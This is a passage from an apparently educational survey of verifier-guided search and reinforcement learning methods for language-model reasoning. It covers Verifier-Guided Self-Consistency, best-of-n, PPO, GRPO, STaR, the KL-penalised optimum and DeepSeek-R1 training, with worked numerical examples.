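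To steer the generator, a system needs the same rule for a single step. Fadeeva and colleagues derive it by writing V(y|x) as a product of step scores, each being the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The target probability of a next step s is then proportional to the sum of P(y|x)V(y|x)^α over all solutions that start with the current prefix followed by s. Each term in this sum has a factor for the prefix, one for s and one for the rest of the solution. The prefix factor is the same for every candidate step, so it cancels, which leaves

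P_α(s | prefix) ∝ P(s | prefix) × V(s | prefix)^α × Q(prefix + s).

Q is V^α for the rest of the solution, averaged over the generator's own continuations. When α = 1 and the verifier is calibrated, Q is the probability that the generator completes the solution correctly.

For example, step A restates the problem and step B opens a useful route.

| | P | V | Q | Product | Probability after reweighting |
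|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.126 | 37% |
| Step B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.216 | 63% |

Both steps are equally likely to be correct, so V alone would leave the choice at 70% to 30% in favour of A. Q shifts the choice towards B.

### Accepting or resampling each step

Fadeeva and colleagues use this rule in a method called Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency. Computing Q exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, so they estimate it with their trained predictor of future success. The generator proposes steps according to P, and the system accepts each with probability (VQ)^α. In the example with α = 1, it accepts A 18% of the time and B 72% of the time. Because the generator proposes A more often, the accepted steps are 37% A and 63% B, which matches the rule.

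The system allows five proposals per step. If it rejects all five, which would happen 12% of the time in the example, it picks one of them at random with weights w/(1 − w), where w is the proposal's acceptance probability. A larger α makes acceptance rarer. At α = 10, the setting with the highest average accuracy in the main experiment, the system rejected all five proposals in about 67% of steps. In most steps, it therefore made a score-weighted choice among five candidates, which only approximates the target. Raising Q to the power α is also an approximation, because the exact rule averages V^α rather than raising the average of V to the power α.

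The experiments used three small generators, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency generated five solutions with up to five proposals per step, beam search kept five prefixes with five candidates each, and the voting methods used 25 solutions. The table gives average accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens per problem in brackets.

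| Method | Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.9% (587) | 34.1% (754) | 58.8% (845) |
| Majority vote | 56.2% (14,778) | 54.2% (15,288) | 67.0% (21,581) |
| Weighted vote | 59.4% (14,791) | 55.3% (15,260) | 70.2% (21,573) |
| Beam search using V | 46.0% (19,837) | 35.9% (42,567) | 65.7% (29,586) |
| Beam search using Q | 58.7% (12,337) | 55.2% (15,646) | 67.0% (11,329) |
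| Beam search using Q, then a vote | 60.7% (12,639) | 61.1% (15,270) | 66.8% (11,562) |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 10 | 63.1% (15,179) | 62.5% (32,970) | 69.7% (19,740) |

Beam search guided only by step correctness generated the most text and, with the Qwen generator, did worse than a single attempt. On one problem about prime numbers, it listed the terms of a sequence up to the 21st. The verifier gave these steps perfect scores even though the steps brought the proof no closer to completion.

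Steering helped most when the generator was weak. The new method beat weighted voting by 7.2 points with Llama and 3.7 with Qwen, but trailed it by half a point with Gemma, the strongest of the three in a single attempt. Even with its best setting for Gemma, the new method led by only 70.4% to 70.2%. Three generators are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern makes sense because a strong generator's samples are more likely to include a correct solution already. With Llama, beam search followed by a vote came within 1.4 points of the new method using less than half the tokens.

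Steering a weak generator step by step can lead it to a correct answer that weighted voting misses. In one geometry problem, a hexagon inscribed in a circle of radius 5 has four sides of length 6 and two equal sides of unknown length. One sampled solution assumed that the four known sides span half the circle. The verifier gave that step a score of only 0.18, but weighted voting uses the scores only after the solutions are complete. All the other samples were wrong too, so voting had no correct answer to choose. With step-by-step steering, the generator found the correct length, 14/5.

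The token counts exclude computation by the verifier, which is nearly five times the size of the Qwen generator. The researchers estimate that the new method used about 6.5 times as much computation as the majority vote. They also tried a verifier with only about 20 million parameters, which reads the generator's internal activations. It needed far less computation, but the new method's best result with it was 56.2%, compared with 55.5% for the majority vote.

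### Finding the most promising opening

Q measures the average outcome from a prefix, but a system that will return only its best solution may do better with a prefix whose outcomes vary widely. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, apply this idea in a two-round search. The generator writes several 100-token openings and completes each one several times, and an outcome reward model scores the completions. For each opening, the system fits the upper end of a normal distribution to the top tenth of the scores and predicts the highest score that opening would reach with many more completions. It then uses the remaining half or so of its budget to complete the opening with the highest predicted score.

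Suppose completions of one opening average 6 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those of another average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 completions is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the predicted maximum is about 7.3 for the first opening and 10 for the second. The search therefore chooses the second opening despite its lower average.

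If the scores are normally distributed and the budget N is large enough, the search provably does at least as well as best-of-n with a larger budget of N^(1+γ). If scores vary as much between openings as within them, γ is 1/8, and the search with 1,000 completions would do at least as well as best-of-n with about 2,400.

In tests on competition mathematics, the search found higher-scoring solutions than best-of-n for the same budget. The size of the gain is unclear because, for the same model and problems, the paper reports a total best-of-n score of 92.9 with 1,000 samples in one place and 119.8 with only 700 in another. The tests measured only the reward model's scores, so they do not show that the search found more correct answers.

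### Matching the method to the problem

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had already found that the best method depends on how hard a problem is for the generator. They drew 2,048 solutions to each competition problem from a PaLM 2 model and divided the problems into five difficulty levels by the fraction of solutions that were correct. They then compared best-of-n, beam search and lookahead, using weighted voting to choose the final answer with each method.

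Overall, beam search beat best-of-n with small budgets but often fell behind it as the budget approached 256 solutions. On the two easiest difficulty levels, larger beam-search budgets lowered accuracy, probably because the generator was already finding correct solutions and further search mainly exploited the verifier's errors. Beam search consistently beat best-of-n on the third and fourth levels, where correct solutions were rarer. No method made much progress on the hardest level. Lookahead generally did worst for the same budget because it has to generate extra text.

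Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This worked about as well when the verifier's average score replaced the true success rate as the measure of difficulty. However, these figures don't count the 2,048 samples used to measure difficulty, so a practical system would need an estimate that takes much less computation.

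Later work added that the verifier matters too. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method depends on the generator and the process reward model as well as the difficulty of the problem. With a method chosen for these conditions, a one-billion-parameter model outscored a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) changed only how the verifier was trained, keeping the same generator and beam search. The best verifier beat one trained only on final answers by 4.9 points when the search drew 12 continuations of each prefix.

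Cinquin and colleagues found no advantage for tree search with a strong mathematical generator. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its companion process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-n with eight solutions averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. A method that always extended the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree reached only 46.0%. The verifier's scores correlated at about 0.5 with final correctness near the end of a solution but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier, so methods that relied on early scores had less reliable information for choosing paths.

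The results of Fadeeva and colleagues are compatible with this. With the Qwen generator, their method beat weighted voting by only 0.6 points on MATH-500, but by much more outside mathematics, with margins of 3.3 points on science questions, 4.7 on common sense and 8.3 on logic puzzles.

### Models that already reason at length

Snell and colleagues also trained their generator to revise its answers, given up to four earlier attempts. Revising in sequence worked best on easy problems, while harder ones often needed a mix of revisions and answers written from scratch. The revisions turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the method still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the answers.

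Newer reasoning models do much of this searching within a single answer. Recent versions of *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describe a long chain of thought as a search for solutions. This makes it harder to prune paths step by step, because the model may be about to correct a mistake it has just made. Fadeeva et al. and Cinquin et al. tested generators that write fairly short solutions, so their results may not apply to these models.

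*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested beam search on eight open models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Keeping more prefixes in the beam left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and R1's accuracy fell sharply once the beam held more than two. But the search ranked prefixes by the generator's own probabilities, so the result does not show that beam search guided by a good verifier would fail.

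The same study found that solution length can help with selection, but whether shorter or longer solutions are better depends on the model. On hard problems, R1's shorter solutions were right 61% of the time and its longer ones 48%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 22% and 45%. Voting among the shortest solutions to hard problems would therefore suit R1 but not Qwen3-32B. No single method was best for every model.

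A developer also has to choose between one longer chain of thought and several shorter ones. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on MATH-500 with s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length. The longer chain used fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but a majority vote over shorter chains could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast because the model generated them in parallel.

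## How does reinforcement learning use a verifier to improve the generator?

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's scores to adjust the generator's parameters, unlike search, which leaves the generator unchanged. The adjustments are meant to make good solutions more likely on the first attempt.

### Text generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of states, actions and rewards. In the usual formulation for language models, set out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the state is the question plus the prefix, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the prefix produces the next state. The rollout ends when the generator writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. The verifier then usually gives one reward for the whole rollout, so the 500 decisions in a 500-token solution share a single score.

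Researchers developed much of reinforcement learning on games and robots, where the available actions differ from a language model's. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, counting a pass, whereas a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000. It may make thousands of these choices in one rollout.

The consequences of each action are also more certain in text than in robotics. A cup may slide or tip over when a robot pushes it, but the software always appends the token the generator picks. All the randomness therefore comes from the generator's choices, unless it uses outside tools such as a search engine. The software can also return to any prefix and continue from it again, which beam search and sampled step labels both rely on.

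The starting point matters even more, because random tokens practically never form a correct solution. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, the chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰. A game-playing program can begin with random moves because even a random game ends with a winner. In the talk *Learning Powerful Models*, Kaiser (2025), one of the developers of OpenAI's reasoning models, explains that reinforcement learning for reasoning has to begin with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and can already reason to some extent.

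### Why the answer cannot correct the reasoning directly

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error in the output. Training then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. This works only if the error changes smoothly with the parameters.

Sampling breaks that link. Suppose the generator gives the correct expansion 3x − 12 a probability of 0.60 and the faulty 3x − 4 a probability of 0.40, and the software draws the faulty one. Raising 0.60 to 0.61 would probably not have changed the draw or the final answer of 9, but a slightly larger increase might have changed the draw and the whole solution. The score of a single rollout therefore stays flat as the parameters change and then jumps, so it has no slope for backpropagation to follow. An answer matcher adds a second break because it outputs only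 0 or 1. Kaiser says that chains of thought are trained with reinforcement learning because their discrete words are sampled.

The average score over all possible rollouts does change smoothly. If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.61, one more rollout in a hundred expands the bracket correctly. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters to raise this average.

### Three sources of signal

One way around the problem is to train the model to imitate finished text. A person writes out the solution to the equation, and training raises the probability of each token in it. Backpropagation works because the text is fixed in advance, and every token supplies some signal. But people have to write the solutions, and the model learns to continue their working instead of its own, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

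Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on text it writes itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the standard method. People compare pairs of texts, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write text that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. This can improve qualities that have no answer key, such as tone. However, the reward is only a prediction of people's opinions, and people often disagree. The paper cites two studies in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

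RLVR takes the reward from a check of the result, such as an answer key or unit tests. It can use the same training algorithm as RLHF and differs only in where the reward comes from. Its drawback is that it works only for results a checker can grade, such as x = 17, and not for questions like whether a joke suited its audience. Kaiser considers this the main obstacle to wider use of RLVR.

### Keeping the successes

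The simplest way to train on a verifier's scores uses only ordinary fine-tuning. The generator produces solutions to each question, the verifier filters out the incorrect ones, and the generator trains on the rest. The process then repeats with the improved generator. Backpropagation works because the remaining solutions are fixed text for the generator to imitate.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop in *STaR* with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They prompted the model with ten worked examples of written-out reasoning, and it then attempted each training question once. They kept the solutions with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next round of solutions. They restarted from the original model each round so that overfitting would not build up.

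The model stops improving once the remaining questions are too hard, because a question it never solves adds nothing to the training data. The researchers therefore put the correct answer in the prompt for failed questions and had the model write reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had found the solution unaided.

GPT-J initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% right on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

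The idea comes from game-playing programs, where Anthony and colleagues called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A slow "expert", usually a tree search, finds better moves than a neural network, the "apprentice", would choose on its own. The apprentice learns to imitate those moves and then guides the next search. STaR replaces the tree search with a single attempt and a check of the answer. Like expert iteration, it uses extra computation to get better output than the model normally produces, then trains the model to produce that output directly.

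*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Google's larger PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. The researchers sampled many solutions per problem instead of one. Training the model on its own correct solutions improved it much more than training it on human-written ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the model overfit to the small set of problems. The researchers left out STaR's hints because hints produced many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning in early tests.

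Filtering also gives easy questions more influence. If the generator attempts each question ten times, a question it solves 80% of the time adds about eight solutions to the training data, and one it solves 10% of the time adds about one. The generator also learns nothing from its wrong attempts, because filtering discards them.

### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods can learn from failures as well as successes. Let P_θ(y|x) be the probability that a generator with parameters θ writes solution y to question x, and let r(y) be the reward. The average reward is

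J(θ) = Σ P_θ(y|x) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible solutions. Its gradient, written ∇J, is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise J fastest:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇P_θ(y|x).

Nobody can add up all possible solutions, and this sum is not yet an average that sampling could estimate. The identity ∇P = P ∇log P turns it into one:

∇J = Σ P_θ(y|x) r(y) ∇log P_θ(y|x).

To estimate this, the training algorithm samples some rollouts, finds the direction that would make each one more probable, multiplies it by that rollout's reward and averages the results. Backpropagation can find the direction because log P_θ(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, which depend smoothly on the parameters. The reward needs no gradient, so any program can supply it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same formula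 holds in an unpredictable environment, because the environment's behaviour does not depend on the policy's parameters and so adds no term to the gradient.

If the reward is 1 or 0, only correct rollouts contribute to the gradient, as in the filtering method. Zelikman and colleagues write that STaR approximates this gradient and takes several training steps on the same batch of solutions.

The gradient estimate is noisy because a single score applies to hundreds of tokens and a few lucky rollouts can dominate a batch. Subtracting a fixed baseline b from every reward can reduce the noise without changing the estimate's average. On average, the baseline adds −b Σ P ∇log P to the gradient, which equals −b Σ ∇P. This term is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0.

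Suppose the generator makes only one choice, between a correct expansion and a faulty one, and picks the correct one 25% of the time. A single parameter sets the log-odds of picking the correct expansion. For this parameter, ∇log P is 0.75 for the correct expansion and −0.25 for the faulty one.

| | Contribution of a correct sample | Contribution of a wrong sample | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
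| No baseline | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 | 0 × −0.25 = 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| Baseline of 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | −0.25 × −0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |

The average is the same, but the variance falls by more than half because wrong samples now also push the parameter in the right direction. The average reward is not always the best baseline, and in the same example with a 75% success rate, it would increase the variance.

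### PPO

A baseline can also vary from token to token. If the baseline is the value of the current prefix, subtracting it from the reward gives the advantage, which measures whether a token made success more or less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which became the standard method for RLHF, trains a value model alongside the generator to estimate each prefix's value.

One simple estimate of a token's advantage is the change in the value model's prediction after that token, which has little noise but is biased by the value model's errors. Another is the final reward minus the prediction before the token, which avoids that bias but is much noisier. PPO usually blends the two, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls the mix.

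PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the generator. Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers often use a batch for several updates, and after the first update the rollouts no longer come from the current generator. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30. Once its probability reaches 0.36, raising it further no longer improves the objective. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower its probability stops at 0.24.

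The value model is typically about as large as the generator, so it takes a lot of extra memory and computation. It is also hard to train because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the reward arrives only at the last one.

### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek researchers in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train DeepSeek-R1, removes the value model. It compares several rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. One round works as follows:

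1. The generator writes G rollouts for each question in a batch.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward rᵢ.
3. The advantage of rollout i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards. Every token in the rollout gets this same advantage.
4. Training updates the parameters to increase the objective below, and the updated generator writes the next batch.

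The objective for one question is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢₜ ],

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i and ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio for its token t. The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. If q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one, then D = q − log q − 1. This is 0 when the two models agree. If training has doubled the token's probability, q is 0.5 and D is 0.19.

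Suppose G is 8, and two rollouts for the equation end at 17 while six end elsewhere. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token in the two correct rollouts more probable and every token in the six wrong ones less probable. This includes any sound steps in the wrong rollouts and any mistakes in the correct ones, because GRPO in this form cannot distinguish sound steps from mistakes. Over many groups, steps that occur more often in correct rollouts become more probable.

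| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push upwards, and a rare failure gets a strong push downwards.

The researchers used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts per question and β set to 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH competition problems. They updated the generator only once per batch, so the probability ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect. The rewards came from a trained reward model, not directly from an answer key. Later RLVR work mostly kept the algorithm and replaced the reward model with a rule-based checker.

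*DeepSeekMath* also compares GRPO with filtering, using a smaller model. At first, filtering fresh rollouts from the current generator worked about as well as filtering rollouts from the starting model. It worked clearly better later, once the two models had diverged. GRPO did better still. The researchers say this is because GRPO penalises bad rollouts and rewards good ones by different amounts. The experiment cannot separate these two advantages, because GRPO used graded scores from the reward model while the filtering methods used only whether an answer was right or wrong.

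### Questions that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the advantage formula is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is 0. The question then gives no direction for improvement, and only the penalty term affects the generator, pulling it back towards the reference model.

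Rollouts for the same question often all receive the same reward when the question is very easy or very hard for the generator. If the generator solves a question 2% of the time, eight rollouts all fail with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%. With 64 rollouts, the probability falls to 27%, but generating them takes about eight times as much compute. If the generator solves a question 50% of the time, all eight rollouts receive the same reward less than 1% of the time. Developers therefore try to choose questions that the generator sometimes solves. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, skips questions whose rollouts all received the same reward and samples others until the batch is full.

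Skipping hard questions saves computation but does not help the generator solve them. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward based only on the outcome leaves the generator exploring with almost no guidance. They also warn that repeatedly penalizing failed attempts can make it explore even less. Like STaR, their method gives the generator hints, but these do not reveal the answer. They first trained a copy of the model to break questions into simpler sub-questions, rewarding it when at least one of several attempts using them succeeded. When the generator's average reward on a question fell below a threshold, they had it try again with the sub-questions in its prompt, then trained it to write the successful solutions without them. Some of these solutions considered only the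 cases covered by the sub-questions, so the researchers used a separate instruction when training on them to limit the harm to the generator.

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) guides the generator with a model already trained by reinforcement learning. In one of every 16 rollouts, if the generator gives a token a much higher probability than the guide does, the system replaces that token with one drawn from the guide. It trains on the guided rollout only if the answer is right, and it stops using the guide after 60 updates. The generator needed fewer updates than with DAPO alone, not counting the full training run needed to produce the guide.

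### The optimum under a penalty

Without the penalty, the best policy for J would put all its probability on the solutions with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. With a right-or-wrong checker, many solutions tie for the highest reward, so a generator that always wrote the same correct solution would score as well as one that used twenty correct methods.

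The penalty gives the generator a reason to keep its variety. Let P(y|x) be the starting model and Q(y) any distribution that training might produce. The objective becomes

F(Q) = Σ Q(y) r(y) − β Σ Q(y) log[Q(y)/P(y|x)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, which is 0 when they are identical and positive otherwise. Putting both terms under one logarithm gives

F(Q) = −β Σ Q(y) log[Q(y) / (P(y|x) exp(r(y)/β))].

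The expression P(y|x) exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to 1, so let Z be its sum over all solutions and define

P*(y|x) = P(y|x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives

F(Q) = −β KL(Q, P*) + β log Z.

Z does not depend on Q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of 0 when Q equals P*. The best policy is therefore P*, which is proportional to P(y|x) exp(r(y)/β). A smaller β lets the reward move the policy further from the starting model.

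Now suppose the reward is the logarithm of the verifier's score, r(y) = log V(y|x). Then exp(r(y)/β) equals V(y|x)^(1/β), and

P*(y|x) = P(y|x) V(y|x)^(1/β) / Z.

This is the verifier-reweighted distribution that the search methods aim for, with α = 1/β. In the earlier example, perfect training with β = 0.5 would raise the share of solutions ending at 17 from 20% to 95%, as search with α = 2 would. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the starting model is the prior, the verifier's score is the evidence, and P* is the updated belief about which solution to write.

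A reward of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones has nearly the same optimum as a reward of log V when β is small. It multiplies the odds of a correct solution by exp(1/β). With β = 0.04, that factor is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so almost all solutions at the optimum are correct, and they keep the relative proportions they had in the starting model. Filtering aims at the same distribution, since discarding the wrong solutions leaves the correct ones in their original proportions.

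Search and training are therefore two ways of approaching one target. Search draws approximate samples from the target for each new question, while training builds an approximation of it into the parameters. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) call this training amortising the search. One training pass over 144,000 questions with 64 rollouts each takes about 9.2 million rollouts. Best-of-64 needs 63 more rollouts per question than a single attempt, so its extra rollouts would reach the same total after about 146,000 user questions. Training also needs compute for the parameter updates, but a popular model may answer that many questions within minutes.

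### Where search and training differ

The derivation assumes that training can reach any distribution and has access to every solution. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's attempts at a question is correct. With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.04, the optimal model would answer correctly more than 99.99% of the time. But the chance that 64 rollouts include a correct solution is only about 64 in a million, so training would almost never have one to reinforce. Search with 64 attempts would fail just as often.

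Best-of-n also differs from P* even with a perfect verifier, because it uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. It always picks a solution scored 0.91 over one scored 0.90, just as it would over one scored 0.10. Dai and Du show that best-of-n is optimal for a penalised objective with a different reward, in which the reward is the logarithm of the solution's rank among the generator's samples (as a fraction) and β is 1/(n − 1). According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), best-of-n may not be close to the optimum for the original reward when the number of samples is limited. If each sample is instead picked with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β), the resulting distribution approaches P* as n grows, and its KL divergence from P* shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

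A trained generator has one set of parameters for all questions, so it can only approximate all the targets at once, and the training method affects which errors it makes. Suppose a problem can be solved with two approaches and the model cannot reproduce the right mixture of them. Fine-tuning on filtered solutions penalises the model for giving either approach a low probability, so the model tends to keep both, even if it also produces some wrong solutions. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty mainly discourages wrong solutions, so the model may drop one of the approaches. Dai and Du attribute this difference to the direction of the KL divergence that each training method minimises.

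Practical training also changes the objective. DAPO removes the KL penalty, so nothing in its objective favours the starting model's mixture of correct solutions over any other. GRPO keeps the penalty but divides each advantage by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the generator nearly always solves or nearly always fails. It also divides by length, so for the same advantage, each token in a wrong 1,000-token rollout gets a tenth of the push it would get in a wrong 100-token rollout. This weakens the pressure against long wrong answers. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the group.

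Some developers reset the reference model during training, as the DeepSeek researchers did in an iterative version of GRPO. If the first stage reached its optimum, that optimum would be proportional to P × V^(1/β). If a second stage then used it as the reference, with the same verifier and β, the new optimum would be proportional to P × V^(2/β). Two stages with β = 1 would have the same target as one stage with β = 0.5. Each reset lets the generator move further from where it started without a change in β.

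Search remains easier to adapt because a developer can replace the verifier and use the new one on the next question, while a trained generator would need more training. Search also applies the verifier to the user's question, whereas a trained generator relies on what it learned from other questions, which may not be enough.

Developers can combine training with search, but training may make the generator's solutions less varied, and 64 nearly identical solutions are little better than one. Dai and Du describe a way to train a generator specifically for best-of-n. Their objective scores only the solution that best-of-n would select, so the generator needs just one good solution among its n attempts and can use the others to try less likely approaches.

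## Does training need tree search or step-by-step rewards?

Basic GRPO learns only from solutions the generator finds on its own, and it gives every token in a solution the same credit. Tree search could find better solutions to learn from, and step rewards could give more credit to the steps that helped. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics in January 2025 without using either, although many researchers had expected successful training to need one or both. Experiments with smaller models have still found gains from each.

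### The AlphaZero loop

The expectation came largely from game-playing programs built by DeepMind. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. AlphaZero, from 2017, started with only the rules of Go, chess or shogi and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network has two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimate predicts the result of the game. Training repeats four steps:

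1. From the current position, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search with several hundred simulations. The search favours moves that the policy rates as likely and moves that have led to positions with high value estimates. Because the network scores each new position, the program doesn't have to play the game out.
2. The program picks a move in proportion to how often the search visited it, and continues until the game ends.
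3. Training adjusts the policy to predict the search's visit shares and the value estimate to predict the final result.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an 800-simulation search visits them 200, 40 and 560 times. The policy's new targets are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70. For each position, training minimises

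(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the game's result, v the predicted result, πₐ the share of visits to move a and pₐ the policy's probability for it. This is expert iteration with a learned value model inside the search.

Language models seemed to have all the parts needed for AlphaGo-style tree search. The generator could serve as the policy, a value model could score prefixes, and an answer key could determine whether a solution was correct. *MC-NEST* (2024) cites AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero as precedents for searching over mathematical solutions. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes AlphaMath, which joined a value model to a language model so that tree search could produce step labels without human annotators. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (November 2024) cites both AlphaMath and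 ReST-MCTS*, another attempt to train a language model on the results of its own tree search.

### What is harder in text

The rules of Go define what counts as a move, but no such rules define what counts as a step of reasoning. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a paragraph may contain several ideas or none.

Text also has far more possible continuations than a Go position, so a reward model has to score prefixes it never saw in training. Pan and colleagues point out that even a small rewording produces a new prefix, which helps explain why such models can give paraphrases quite different scores.

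Long chains of thought make values especially hard to predict, because the generator may correct an early mistake thousands of tokens later. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare PPO, which uses a value model, with GRPO, which doesn't, by training a 16-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with each. PPO did better when it relied less on the value model. With the parameter that mixes advantage estimates at a common setting of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, which ignores the value model's predictions at later tokens, it nearly caught up.

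Self-play also keeps games informative, because AlphaZero's opponent is always about as strong as AlphaZero. A fixed set of mathematics problems becomes too easy as the generator improves, and its hardest problems may yield no correct solutions to learn from.

### Training DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a fuller account in *Nature* that September. The researchers first trained R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, without first showing it any worked solutions. The prompt asked for reasoning inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. Half the reward was for a correct result, checked by an answer matcher or code tests, and half was for using the tags, so the content of the reasoning was not scored.

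Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million rollouts. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001), and a copy of the current generator replaced the reference model every 400 updates.

During training, Guo and colleagues tested R1-Zero on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its accuracy in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although no reward depended directly on length. They increasingly included checks and alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. After 8,200 updates, the researchers raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The old limit had probably been cutting off some solutions before they reached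 an answer.

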